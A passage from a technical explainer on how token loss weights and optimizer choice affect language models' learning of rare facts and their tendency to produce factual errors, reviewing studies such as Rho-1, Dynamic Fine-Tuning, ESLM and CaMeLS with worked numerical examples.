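In terms of the gradient, a token with a loss of 5 nats has a probability of 0.0067 and a push of 1.99, almost the maximum, so each mention of the unknown fact pushes the model about as hard as any single token can. But the fact is rarely mentioned. With a million tokens per batch, training takes 10 million steps, and the fact appears in about one step out of every 100,000. Between mentions, training keeps adjusting the same parameters to fit other text.

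A billion facts of this kind would together supply 1% of the tokens, and learning them all would lower the average loss by 0.05 nats. Training therefore rewards a model for learning many rare facts, even though the reward for any one of them is negligible. Many facts have far fewer than 100 mentions, and some have only one.

How well a model learns a fact depends on how varied its mentions are, as well as how many there are. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of invented people. With one biography per person, a model with 160 million parameters got the first token of an attribute right 96% of the time in the biographies it had trained on, but only 15% of the time in new wordings. With five differently worded biographies per person, it scored about 95% on both. The model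 trained on one biography per person had stored the sentences without being able to use the facts elsewhere. A hundred copies of one press release may therefore teach a model less than a few independent accounts.

### What the optimizer changes

How far the parameters move depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into an update. Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the parameters, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with the gradient from one batch. Under both, a rare token's low frequency limits how much it changes the parameters.

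*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) shows this for the output weights, where each vocabulary item has its own parameters. The gradient for an item has two parts. One comes from every position in the batch and lowers the item's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The other comes only from positions where the item was the right answer, and raises its score. If an item occurs once in a batch of a million tokens, averaging divides the part that raises its score by a million.

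Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of how large that gradient usually is. A parameter with tiny gradients can therefore move about as far as one with large gradients.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain the consequences with a toy problem. Each token has one parameter at distance w from its ideal value, and its loss is πw²/2, where π is the token's frequency. With step size α, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance by 1 − απ. A step size of 10 brings the parameter of a token with frequency 0.1 to its ideal value in one step, but leaves that of a token with frequency 0.0001 at 99.9% of its original distance. After 1,000 steps, 37% of that distance remains. A much larger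 step size would make the frequent token's parameter overshoot. Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, uses only the direction of each gradient, so it moves both parameters equally fast.

Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, the smallest GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia text. They divided the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency, each covering about 10% of the tokens in the data. SGD made little or no progress on the groups of rare items, while Adam made progress on all ten. The problem also appeared with images. When they added about 10,000 rare classes to a set of handwritten digits, plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the images, while Adam learned both halves.

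Rare tokens matter to the average because there are so many different ones. Under Zipf's law, which approximately describes natural language, the k-th most frequent token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that followed the law exactly, the 45,000 least frequent would make up a fifth of the text, although each would occur at most once per 57,000 tokens on average.

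Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, proved this for a simple model that ignores context and learns only how often each token occurs. Its gradient for each token is the predicted frequency minus the true one. If the model underestimates the frequency of a token that occurs once in a million, the gradient can't exceed a millionth in size. They proved that the number of steps needed grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size for gradient descent, but only with the square of its logarithm for sign descent. Explaining Adam's advantage in this setting remains an open problem.

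In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found that carefully tuned SGD could match Adam when batches were small, and could even outperform it with a model of 1 billion parameters. In their main experiments, SGD fell behind with batches of 1,024 passages of 512 tokens, most of all on rare tokens. With 64 passages per batch, it had no extra disadvantage on rare tokens. Rarity alone therefore does not make SGD fail. But developers of large models use large batches for efficiency, where the choice of optimizer matters a great deal for rare tokens.

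Adam can also make a model give rare tokens too little probability. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) compares the probability that a small language model gives rare tokens with their true frequency. A negative score means the probability is too low. Adam scored −2.72 and AdamW −2.25, while SGD scored −0.22, which reflects only unfinished training. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, scored −0.14.

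A likely reason is that Adam's estimate of a gradient's usual size fades too soon. A rare, large upward push raises the estimate, which limits the upward step. As the estimate fades, the many small downward pushes produce larger steps. AMSGrad prevents this by keeping the largest estimate it has had. The effect depends on how quickly the estimate fades, and the Adam and AdamW scores come from a decay setting of 0.95, which Srećković and colleagues describe as common. It's not clear how large the bias is in full-scale models.

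A rare token is different from a rare fact. "London" is a common token, but the fact that an obscure poet was born there is rare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing facts in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about the birthdays, employers and other details of over 200,000 invented people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. The researchers then checked whether the first token of each answer was right.

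Models trained with SGD, Adam and a newer optimizer called Muon all became nearly perfect on the people who appeared often. On people who appeared rarely, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did substantially better than Adam. Muon rescales the update to a whole matrix of parameters so that every independent direction in it has about the same strength. If different facts lie along different directions, as the researchers argue, the details of a rarely mentioned person get as strong an update as those of an often mentioned one. Adam doesn't guarantee this because it rescales each parameter separately, and one parameter can help to store many facts.

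## How would other weights change what the model learns to predict?

An optimizer such as Muon changes how far each training step moves the parameters, but not which predictions have the lowest loss. Unequal token weights can also change those predictions if the weight varies with the token that comes next.

### The lowest point of a weighted loss

As before, let r_j be the true probability that token j comes next in a given context, and p_j the model's probability for it. Suppose the training software multiplies the loss by w_j whenever the next token is j. The average loss in this context is then

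$$-\sum_j r_j w_j \log p_j$$

Without weights, each occurrence contributes p_j − t_j to the gradient for the score of token j. With weights, that contribution grows or shrinks by the weight of the token that actually came next. Averaged over many occurrences, the gradient is

$$p_j\sum_k w_k r_k - w_j r_j \qquad\text{which is zero when}\qquad p_j = \frac{w_j r_j}{\sum_k w_k r_k}$$

The ideal model therefore gives each token a probability proportional to its weight times its true frequency. If every possible next token has the same weight, the weight cancels and p_j equals r_j, as it does under uniform weighting. If the weights differ, the ideal model no longer matches the text. (Some weights also depend on text that comes later. In that case w_j is the average weight over the occurrences in which j came next.)

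Gneiting and Ranjan showed this result for forecasts in 2011, according to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015). When a score is weighted by outcome, a forecaster does best by overstating the probability of the heavily weighted outcomes. One simulation in the paper compared a perfect forecast with one that was always 2.5 units too high. Over all observations, the perfect forecast had an average log loss of 1.22 and the biased one 5.90. On the largest 5% of observations alone, the biased forecast had the lower loss, 1.88 compared with 2.30.

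The same rule appears in work on classifiers. *AutoBalance* (2022), a paper on data with rare classes, reports that weighting a class has the same effect as multiplying its frequency. *StateComp* (2026) proves this for two outcomes, where weighting multiplies the odds of the first outcome by the ratio of its weight to the second's.

### After "She was born in"

Suppose that in the training text, "She was born in" continues with a place name 40% of the time and with something vaguer, such as "a small village", 60% of the time. If place names have five times the weight, the ideal model gives them a total probability of

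$$\frac{5\times 0.4}{5\times 0.4 + 1\times 0.6} = \frac{2.0}{2.6} \approx 0.77$$

The model now predicts a specific place almost twice as often as one appears in the text. The relative probabilities of the place names stay the same, so if London was twice as likely as Paris before, it still is.

Giving factual tokens a heavier weight could increase confident errors. For an obscure poet, the model might pick the right town only a quarter of the time when it names one. Out of 100 generated sentences, 40 would name a town under uniform weighting, and 30 of those would be false. With the heavier weight, 77 would name a town and 58 of those would be false, because the model would name towns more often but no more accurately.

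The problem would remain even if the model always picked the most probable token. If "a" had a probability of 0.20 and the most likely town 0.10, the model would write "a". Weighting would change these probabilities to 0.08 and 0.19, so the model would name the town instead.

Anyone who knows the weights can reverse the distortion by dividing each probability by its weight and rescaling. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether training with weights is still useful. They trained one model on chest X-rays with a loss that gave cases of pneumonia 99 times the weight of other cases, and another without weights, adjusting its predictions afterwards. The second method had the lower weighted loss at every stage of training and in every run, and a test on ordinary photographs also favored it. They argue that a heavy weight inflates every prediction of pneumonia,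 which leaves less to gain from telling the cases apart. They didn't test language models, but a model that names a place after almost every "born in" similarly gains little from learning when a place belongs there.

Developers could target the weight better by applying it only to the part of the loss that comes from doubt about which place comes next. In the Lovelace example, that part was only 0.15 of the 0.51 nats of loss on "London". Multiplying it by five would increase the penalty for the wrong city without rewarding the model for naming cities more often. Lerch and colleagues describe a score of this kind, the conditional likelihood, under which the true probabilities remain the best forecast. Using it in training would require a list of the place names that could fill each slot, which brings back the tagging problem.

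### When the weight depends only on the context

A weight that is the same for every possible next token in a given context leaves the ideal model unchanged, but it can change what a real model learns. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line must miss some of the points, and the weights determine which ones. Similarly, a language model with too few parameters can't learn everything, so extra weight on contexts where facts come next could shift some of its capacity towards facts.

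Weights also affect how quickly the model learns. Under plain gradient descent, a weight of five on one mention of a fact has roughly the same effect as five mentions in the same batch. That could matter for a fact that appears in one batch out of 100,000. But the five mentions would be identical, and the experiment with invented biographies suggests that identical mentions help less than varied ones. The effect is harder to predict under Adam, which rescales the gradients.

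Byrd and Lipton also found evidence that large networks can learn to make much the same predictions whatever the weights. They trained a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, weighting either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many photographs the network labelled as dogs, but the effect faded over 1,000 passes through the data. Models trained with different class weights eventually agreed with one another about as often as models that differed only in their random starting values. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of the finding.

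Although these weights varied with the correct answer, the formula predicts no lasting distortion, because each training photograph has only one label. The true probability of that label is 1 and of the other 0, so any positive weight cancels. A network that can fit every example perfectly therefore doesn't have to trade off one example against another. When the researchers penalized large parameter values, which prevents such a perfect fit, some of the effect returned. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) similarly reports that a simple linear model shifted towards the heavily weighted label when no line could separate the two classes, but that weighting made no difference to deep networks on an unbalanced set of photographs.

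The objection is weaker for pre-training. A language model that had memorized every document would predict each next token with certainty, whatever the weights, but no model comes close to memorizing trillions of tokens. A phrase like "She was born in" also has many continuations, and the model must spread its probability over them. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to the photograph experiment, but developers usually stop after a few passes over the data, when weights still matter.

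### Which schemes distort the ideal model?

The test is whether someone who had read only the text so far could state the weight.

| What sets the weight | Known before the next token? | Effect on the ideal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens since the sentence began | Yes | None |
| Whether the token is in the second half of the sentence | Only partly | Favors ending the sentence |
| Role in a fixed template | Almost always | Usually none |
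| Entropy of the model's prediction | Yes | None |
| Rarity of the word | No | Favors the heavily weighted words |
| Loss compared with a reference model's loss | No | Pulls towards the reference model |
| The model's own probability for the token | No | Favors the likeliest token |

Whether a token is in the second half of a sentence depends on where the sentence ends, not only on the context before the token. Suppose training counts only tokens in the second half of each sentence, and the sixth token is a full stop 10% of the time. That full stop always counts because it ends the sentence. Any other sixth token counts only if the sentence has fewer than 12 tokens. If 30% of those other tokens count, the ideal probability of the full stop rises from 0.10 to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or about 0.27.

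Heimann and Jacob's class-balanced loss weights tokens by role, giving the answers, the citations and the connecting prose a third of the total weight each. In the housing law set, this multiplies the weight of an answer token by 6.5 and that of a citation token by about 0.4, compared with uniform weighting. A setting between 0 and 1 interpolates between the two weightings.

The weight in these texts depends almost entirely on the context because the template fixes the order of the roles. "Yes" and "No" have the same weight, for example, so the ideal probability of "Yes" doesn't change. In ordinary prose, a place name after "She was born in" would be payload but "a small village" would be scaffold, so the birthplace distortion would return.

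The researchers also tried giving equal total weight to every unbroken run of tokens with the same role, so a token in a two-token value weighs twice as much as one in a four-token value. If a two-token value and a four-token value were equally common in some context, the ideal model would begin the shorter one two thirds of the time. In practice the two versions rarely gave different results, which Heimann and Jacob attribute to run lengths varying little within each role.

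The entropy of a prediction can be computed before the next token is revealed, so entropy weights depend only on the context. One method that Li and colleagues describe, MiLe Loss, gives more weight to positions where the model is uncertain. Another, EKSFT, instead excludes such positions from the ordinary loss and keeps the model's predictions there close to those of a reference model.

Li and colleagues' own scheme depends on the token itself. They multiply the number of times a token occurs in its passage by a rarity score, which is higher when fewer recent passages contain the token. In one experiment they kept 128 passages for comparison, which gives a score of 1 to a token found in all of them and about 5.2 to a token found in only one. The scheme is meant to reduce the weight of words like "the". But the count within the passage can reverse this. If "the" occurred 12 times, its weight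 before rescaling would be 12, while a name that occurred once would get 5.2. In either case, the weighting distorts the ideal model towards the words with more weight.

The method of Lin and colleagues selects tokens on which the model's loss is high compared with that of a reference model, so the selection also depends on which token came next. In a simplified version, training counts a token only if the reference model gives it a higher probability than the model does. Suppose the reference model gives place names a probability of 60% after "She was born in", while they follow that phrase 40% of the time in the text. When the model's probability for place names is below 60%, only the place names count and the probability rises, but above 60% only the vaguer continuations count and it falls. The model therefore settles at 60% instead of 40%. The real method ranks tokens across a whole batch,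 so the model is drawn less exactly to the reference model's probabilities, but the choice of reference model still matters.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by p, the probability the model currently gives that token. The software treats this multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient. Since the gradient of log p is 1/p times the gradient of p, the multiplier cancels the 1/p, and training maximizes p instead of log p.

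For a correct token with probability q, this reduces the push on the model's scores from 2(1 − q) to 2q(1 − q).

| Probability of the correct token | Push with uniform weights | Push with Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |

Under Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the push for an unknown fact with a loss of 5 nats falls from 1.99 to 0.013, so it would take about 150 mentions to match one mention under uniform weighting. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same effect as a change of target. Ordinary fine-tuning aims at a probability of 1 for the token that came next, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning aims at 2q − q², where q is the model's current probability for that token. For this fact, that target is only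 0.013.

Wu and colleagues designed the rule for this purpose. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning divides by p, which makes the gradients on improbable tokens too large and training unstable. At the model's output, however, the gradient of p shrinks in proportion to p when p is small. The division only cancels this shrinkage, so the ordinary push has a limit of 2.

The rule also changes the ideal model. Averaged over many occurrences, it maximizes the sum of r_j p_j. If "a" follows 60% of the time and "London" 40%, a model that matches these frequencies scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always predicts "a" scores 0.60. The sum is highest when all the probability is on the most common token. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that the model sharpens towards this point step by step, provided one token is the most common and the model starts with some probability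 on it. For a person the model has learned nothing about, the most common token could be a popular birthplace, which the model would then predict with near certainty.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, observed the sharpening in a 7-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned on medical exam questions. They sorted tokens into five groups by the probability the model initially gave them. Probabilities in the top groups quickly rose to nearly 1, while those in the lowest groups fell towards zero. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly finds that the model drifts increasingly far from its starting point.

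Wang and colleagues break the loop by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. The ideal probability is then proportional to the text's frequency times the original model's probability, so it no longer collapses onto one token. However, a new fact still starts with a tiny weight and now keeps it throughout training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that important tokens in specialized fields may begin with a low probability, and propose a second version that selects tokens by how much probability the original model gave to likelier alternatives. Wu and colleagues recommend ordinary fine-tuning for teaching facts, because their own method lowered a model's accuracy on factual questions.

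## What happened when models were trained on general text with other weights?

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce factual errors with a selective loss in 2022. Later methods had other aims, such as saving computing power, improving mathematics or stopping models from copying their training data, so their results are less informative about factual errors.

### Counting only the end of each sentence

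Lee and colleagues argued that the later part of a sentence matters more for its truth, so they trained with a "sentence completion loss". For each sentence, they choose a position called the pivot, set the loss to zero on every token before it, and train on the rest. The model still reads the whole sentence.

The first four of the nine tokens, including "Ada" and "born", get no weight if the pivot is the midpoint of "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815." "London" and "1815" are two of the remaining five, so their share of the weight rises from 22% to 40%.

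The researchers tried three pivots: the midpoint, a random point between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, and the word that a grammar parser marks as the root of the sentence, usually the main verb. They further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, then had it continue thousands of prompts. They drew each new token at random from the most probable ones, which together held 90% of the probability.

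They scored the text in two ways. The named-entity error is the share of names in the text that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, so lower is better. The entailment ratio is the share of texts that follow from a Wikipedia sentence, according to a second model, so higher is better. In a check on 200 texts, both scores agreed well with one researcher's verdicts (correlations of −0.77 and 0.81), but less well with a majority vote of that researcher and two paid annotators (−0.46 and 0.47).

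These are the results on true prompts:

| Further training of the 1.3-billion-parameter model | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Wikipedia, uniform weights | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| Wikipedia with article titles added, uniform weights | 34.4% | 4.2% |
| Titles added, loss masked before the midpoint | 31.6% | 7.6% |
| Titles added, loss masked before a random pivot | 32.0% | 7.9% |
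| Titles added, loss masked before the root | 32.5% | 6.7% |

The titles in the table are a separate change to the text. Training software cuts long documents into chunks, so a model may be trained on "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois" without the text that identifies "he". Lee and colleagues therefore put the article's title before each sentence.

Compared with ordinary training on Wikipedia, adding titles and masking with a midpoint pivot lowered the named-entity error by 20.9 points. Titles accounted for 18.1 of those points and masking for the other 2.8. Masking had the larger effect on the entailment ratio, adding 3.4 points, while titles added 1.4. Every model with masking in this comparison also had titles, so it doesn't show what masking would do alone.

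Some of the gain in entailment may come from more predictable text. When the original model always picked its most probable token, its entailment ratio rose from 2.9% to 12.9% with no further training, but a third of its output was stuck in repetition. Under a sampling method that narrows the choice of tokens as each sentence goes on, masking doubled the entailment ratio from 8.7% to 17.4% but also raised repetition from 8.0% to 14.4%.

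The root pivot improved both scores the least, although the three pivots were close. It should have worked best if the extra weight on the claim mattered most, because the claim usually follows the verb. The researchers recommend the midpoint because it's the simplest.

They also applied titles and the midpoint pivot together to their 530-billion-parameter model. Its named-entity error fell from 33.3% to 18.3%, and its entailment ratio rose from 11.8% to 19.3%. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes at this size, but if they worked as they did in the smaller model, most of the improvement on names came from the titles.

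Extra weight on names is an older idea in models that learn by filling in blanks. REALM, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, hid names and dates in a sentence and learned to restore them with the help of retrieved documents, so in effect factual tokens got all of the weight. This is easier in fill-in-the-blank training, which already involves choosing which words to hide. In next-token training every word is a target, so a developer has to remove or shrink the loss on the non-factual ones.

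### Training on the tokens that a reference model finds easier

Lin and colleagues developed the best-known selective loss for general text and used it to train their Rho-1 models. They designed the three-step method to focus training on tokens that are both useful and learnable, after finding that the loss on only about a quarter of tokens fell clearly during ordinary training.

1. Train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen collection of text. For the general version, this was 1.9 billion tokens from public collections such as Tulu-v2 and OpenHermes-2.5, which consist of instructions with answers. The reference model starts from the same base model as the one to be trained.
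2. For each token in the large training set, subtract the reference model's loss from the loss of the model in training. The difference is the excess loss.
3. Rank the tokens in each batch by excess loss, keep the top 60% or 70%, and average the loss over those tokens only.

The subtraction removes two kinds of token. Easy tokens have almost no loss under either model, so their excess loss is close to zero. Unpredictable tokens have a high loss under both, so their excess loss is small too.

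In the Lovelace sentence, suppose the curated text included a biography of Ada Lovelace. The reference model would then know her birthplace and birth year better than the model in training does. With invented probabilities for the reference model, four of the tokens would have these losses in nats:

| Token | Model in training | Reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
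| London | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Ada | 7.60 | 7.42 | 0.18 |
| in (before "London") | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The two facts now rank above "Ada", which accounted for more than half of the ordinary loss. But if the curated text never mentioned Lovelace, the reference model would predict "London" and "1815" no better than the base model, so their excess loss would be near zero and they would rank alongside "in". The method therefore favors facts that the curated text contains, and most facts in a large web corpus will be missing from a collection about a fortieth of its size.

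The ranking also changes as the model learns. Once the model gives "1815" a probability above the reference model's 0.90, the date's excess loss is negative and it falls towards the bottom of the ranking. The reference model's knowledge therefore roughly limits how well the model learns facts of this kind, in line with the earlier result that this selection pulls the model towards the reference model.

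Even a perfect selection would raise factual tokens' share of the weight only moderately. If the software keeps 60% of the tokens, each kept token gets 1.67 times its former weight. Factual tokens that made up 10% of the text could then rise to at most 16.7% of the weight, or 14.3% if the software keeps 70%.

### What Rho-1 gained

Lin and colleagues continued training TinyLlama-1B on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematical pages, mixed in the ratio 6:3:1, and computed the loss on only 60% of the tokens. This improved results by an average of 6.8% across 15 benchmarks compared with ordinary training on the same text. The gains in code and mathematics were over 10%, so the average gain on the remaining benchmarks must have been below 6.8%.

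The benchmarks closest to testing factual knowledge are MMLU and AGIEval, which use exam questions, and ARC and OpenBookQA, which use school science questions. Most of these questions are multiple choice, and many need reasoning as well as knowledge. A model that picks the right answer from a list may still fail to produce it without the list. None of the 15 benchmarks measures how often the model makes false statements when it writes freely.

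In the mathematics experiments, after further training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, the selective loss beat ordinary training by an average of 16.5 points across nine tests with a 1-billion-parameter model and 10.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. Both models gained least on the science, engineering and mathematics questions of MMLU. The smaller model's score there rose from 23.0% to 24.7%, which is no better than guessing among four options, and the larger model's rose from 52.6% to 54.6%. Both models gained more than 23 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

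That pattern suggests that the method mainly steers a model towards the material in the curated text. The reference model for mathematics was trained on half a billion tokens of mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models. Lin and colleagues found that most of the tokens their method selected from the web pages were closely related to mathematics. A mathematical token can also be factual, but the method selected tokens by subject matter.

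They also tested selection without curated text. They trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model and used it only to filter out tokens that it predicted poorly or with high uncertainty. The best version raised the average over six mathematics tests from 21.5% to 24.8%, a gain of 3.3 points. Using a reference model trained on curated text had raised the same average by 22.6 points. The two experiments scored tokens differently, so the comparison is rough, but about six sevenths of the 22.6-point gain seems to depend on the curated text.

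The filter in that second experiment is poorly suited to rare facts. It drops tokens on which the reference model has a high loss or is very uncertain, on the reasoning that tokens still uncertain after a full round of training are probably noise. A rare fact, such as the birthplace of an obscure poet, can meet the same criteria, so the filter would drop it too. A mathematics test can't show whether the model lost such facts.

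Lin and colleagues report that the loss on the unselected tokens rose considerably during the mathematics run. They saw no harmful effects, but suggest that adding an ordinary loss on general text and code could prevent the model from specializing too much. They tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters or 100 billion tokens, and they raise the possibility that very large models learn to concentrate on useful tokens without help. They also suggest training a reference model to emphasize truthfulness, which would make the method more relevant to hallucination.

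### Selecting hard tokens without a reference model

Training a reference model and running it on every token costs computing power. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, remove it and let the model in training choose its own tokens. The software first runs only the bottom layer or layers of the model on each passage in a batch and drops the passages with the lowest average score. It then runs the full model on the remaining passages and drops the tokens with the lowest scores. One version uses the token's loss as the score, and another uses the entropy of the model's prediction. (MiLe Loss also uses entropy, but it keeps every token.)

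The researchers tried dropping 5%, 10% or 20% at each stage. At 10%, the software keeps 90% of the passages and then 90% of their tokens, or 81% overall, so the weight of each remaining token rises by a factor of 1.23. That is a small change, and the gradient changes even less in the version that uses the loss, because the tokens it drops have the lowest loss in the batch and contribute little to the gradient. The remaining tokens' gradients all grow by the same factor, and AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, largely cancels such a rescaling.

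Bal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on a 6-billion-token mixture of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. They mainly wanted to reach a given loss with fewer calculations, and in one comparison a 350-million-parameter model needed 22.5% fewer. This did not shorten training, because current chips work best on dense blocks of numbers and skipping scattered tokens breaks these up. The smallest model took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach the target loss, compared with 5.3 hours with uniform weighting.

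One of their tests, TriviaQA, comes close to measuring factual recall. The model must answer a trivia question after seeing a single example. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in three comparisons. The second text mixture is 23% Wikipedia instead of 14%.

| Model and text | Uniform weights | ESLM by loss | ESLM by entropy | Rho-1's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, equal mixture | 0.78% | 1.28% | 0.66% | 0.90% |
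| 124 million parameters, more Wikipedia | 1.00% | 1.84% | 1.45% | 1.12% |
| 350 million parameters, equal mixture | 3.29% | 3.38% | 2.71% | 2.63% |

Selecting by loss scored best each time, and for the smallest model its advantage was several times the standard error. For the model with 350 million parameters, the advantage shrank to 0.09 points, less than the standard error of 0.13. Selecting by entropy was worse than uniform weighting in two of the three comparisons. The reported scores are also the best that each model reached during training, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate. Most importantly, a model that answers one or two questions in a hundred correctly has too little knowledge for its score to be strong evidence about hallucination in a useful model.

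The differences were also small across all nine of their tests. On the equal mixture, the smallest model averaged 38.5% with uniform weighting, 39.4% with selection by loss and 39.0% with selection by entropy. Bal and colleagues describe the savings in computation as the more consistent result.

### A partial check on Rho-1

The last column of the table gives the results of a version of the Rho-1 method that Bal and colleagues ran for comparison. It had almost no effect on the average score over the nine tests, which was 38.5% with both this method and uniform weighting in the first setting, 39.1% against 39.6% for uniform weighting in the second, and 42.9% against 42.8% in the third.

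This isn't a full replication, because the reference model was different. Bal and colleagues considered training a high-quality reference model the main obstacle to using the method, so they used a GPT-2 model already trained on the same mixture with uniform weights. That model had no curated text to learn from, so their result agrees with the experiment in which Lin and colleagues left out the curated text and lost most of the gain. Bal and colleagues' models were also much smaller than TinyLlama and started from random parameters, whereas TinyLlama had finished its ordinary pre-training.

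The two sets of experiments suggest that a selective loss is useful when someone can supply a better source than the general text. For factual accuracy, that source would have to be a reference model trained on the relevant facts. A developer with the text to train such a model could also train the main model on it directly.

### Giving more weight to distinctive words

Li and colleagues keep every token and apply the weights described earlier, which combine a token's count in its passage with its rarity elsewhere (TF-IDF). They then rescale the weights to average 1. This adds less than 3% to the computing time.

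The researchers mainly wanted to reduce verbatim memorization, which can expose private or copyrighted text. They inserted 100 Wikipedia passages, each repeated ten times at random places, into 20,000 passages of general text. They then fine-tuned five open models, with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, for one pass over this collection. Most experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Afterward, they showed each model the beginning of an inserted passage and measured the longest stretch of its continuation that matched the original exactly.

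Under LoRA, this stretch was 14% shorter on average with the TF-IDF weights than with uniform ones, a difference of less than one token. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had the largest reduction, from an average of 4.46 tokens to 3.55. TinyLlama's average barely changed. When the researchers instead trained all of TinyLlama's parameters, the average fell from 8.30 tokens to 3.50, and the longest match fell from 128 tokens to 18.

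Perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved in five of the six configurations. The exception was Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, where it rose from 17.23 to 18.36. The improvements are surprising at first because uniform weighting trains a model for exactly this score. Overfitting may explain the largest one, from 20.94 to 16.06, which occurred when all of TinyLlama's parameters were trainable and the uniformly trained model had memorized the most.

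The researchers also fine-tuned the models on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a short passage by copying text from it. The share of exactly correct answers was 0.3 to 1.4 points lower with TF-IDF weights. Li and colleagues attributed the difference to noise, but the share fell in all six configurations. If the weights made no difference and each configuration were equally likely to go up or down, all six would fall about once in 64 tries, so the small decline may be real.

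None of these tests measures how well a model recalls facts. In SQuAD, the answer is in the passage the model is given. The memorization test does involve recalled text, but recall counts as a fault there, and the test can't distinguish memorized facts from memorized wording.

In one example, the researchers gave fully fine-tuned versions of TinyLlama the opening words of an inserted passage about an arsenal in Little Rock. The uniformly trained model continued with the original text, in which a company of sixty-five soldiers moved to Little Rock in November 1860. The model trained with TF-IDF weights wrote that the arsenal officially closed in 1917, when the United States had a force of over 100,000 men. By the researchers' measure, the second continuation is better because it overlaps with the original by only two tokens. But it replaces the recorded events with a closing date that isn't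 in the original continuation. Finding out how often this happens would require testing the models on facts from the inserted passages, with questions in new wording.

The weights may also miss many names, because the pieces of a rare surname can be common in other words and would then get little extra weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They also haven't used the weights to train a model from scratch, and they warn that giving function words less weight from the start could slow the learning of grammar.

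## What happened when new facts were taught with other weights?

Tests on general text rarely show whether a model learned a particular fact, because nobody knows in advance which facts it lacked. Several research groups have instead chosen the facts, trained a model on text that states them, and then asked the model about them.

### Learning the weights from questions

Hu and colleagues used a second model to set the token weights in a 2023 method called CaMeLS (Context-aware Meta-learned Loss Scaling). They fine-tuned models to answer questions, then updated them on streams of new documents. Afterward, they asked the models questions about the documents without showing the text again. The three streams contained 1,665 news articles, 1,170 Wikipedia paragraphs, and 3,001 paragraphs from the *New York Times*.

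The weighting model is a small language model with 82 million parameters that reads a document and outputs a weight for each token. Training it takes two nested loops.

1. In the inner loop, the weighting model assigns weights w to the tokens of a document x. A small stand-in for the model that will later need updating then takes one gradient step on the weighted loss L, which changes its parameters from θ to θ′:

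$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, w)$$

2. In the outer loop, the updated stand-in gets a question q about the document, and the software computes its loss on the correct answer y. It adds a penalty D for any change in the stand-in's predictions on unrelated web text:

$$-\log P_{\theta'}(y \mid q) + 0.1\,D$$

The software then traces this second loss back through the inner step to adjust the weighting model. A token therefore gets a high weight only if training on it helps the stand-in answer the question. The researchers ran the inner loop on six documents in a row before each outer step, so that the weights would also help the stand-in retain what it had learned from earlier documents.

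Most of the learned weights were close to one of two values, so the weighting model in effect sorted tokens into informative and uninformative ones. Proper nouns and numbers most often got high weights. To test whether the type of word was enough, Hu and colleagues gave each token either the average weight for its part of speech or a weight drawn at random from tokens of the same part of speech. Neither version clearly improved the answers, and some results were worse than with uniform weighting. An article may contain dozens of names, and extra weight on all of them doesn't help much if a reader would only ask about two or three.

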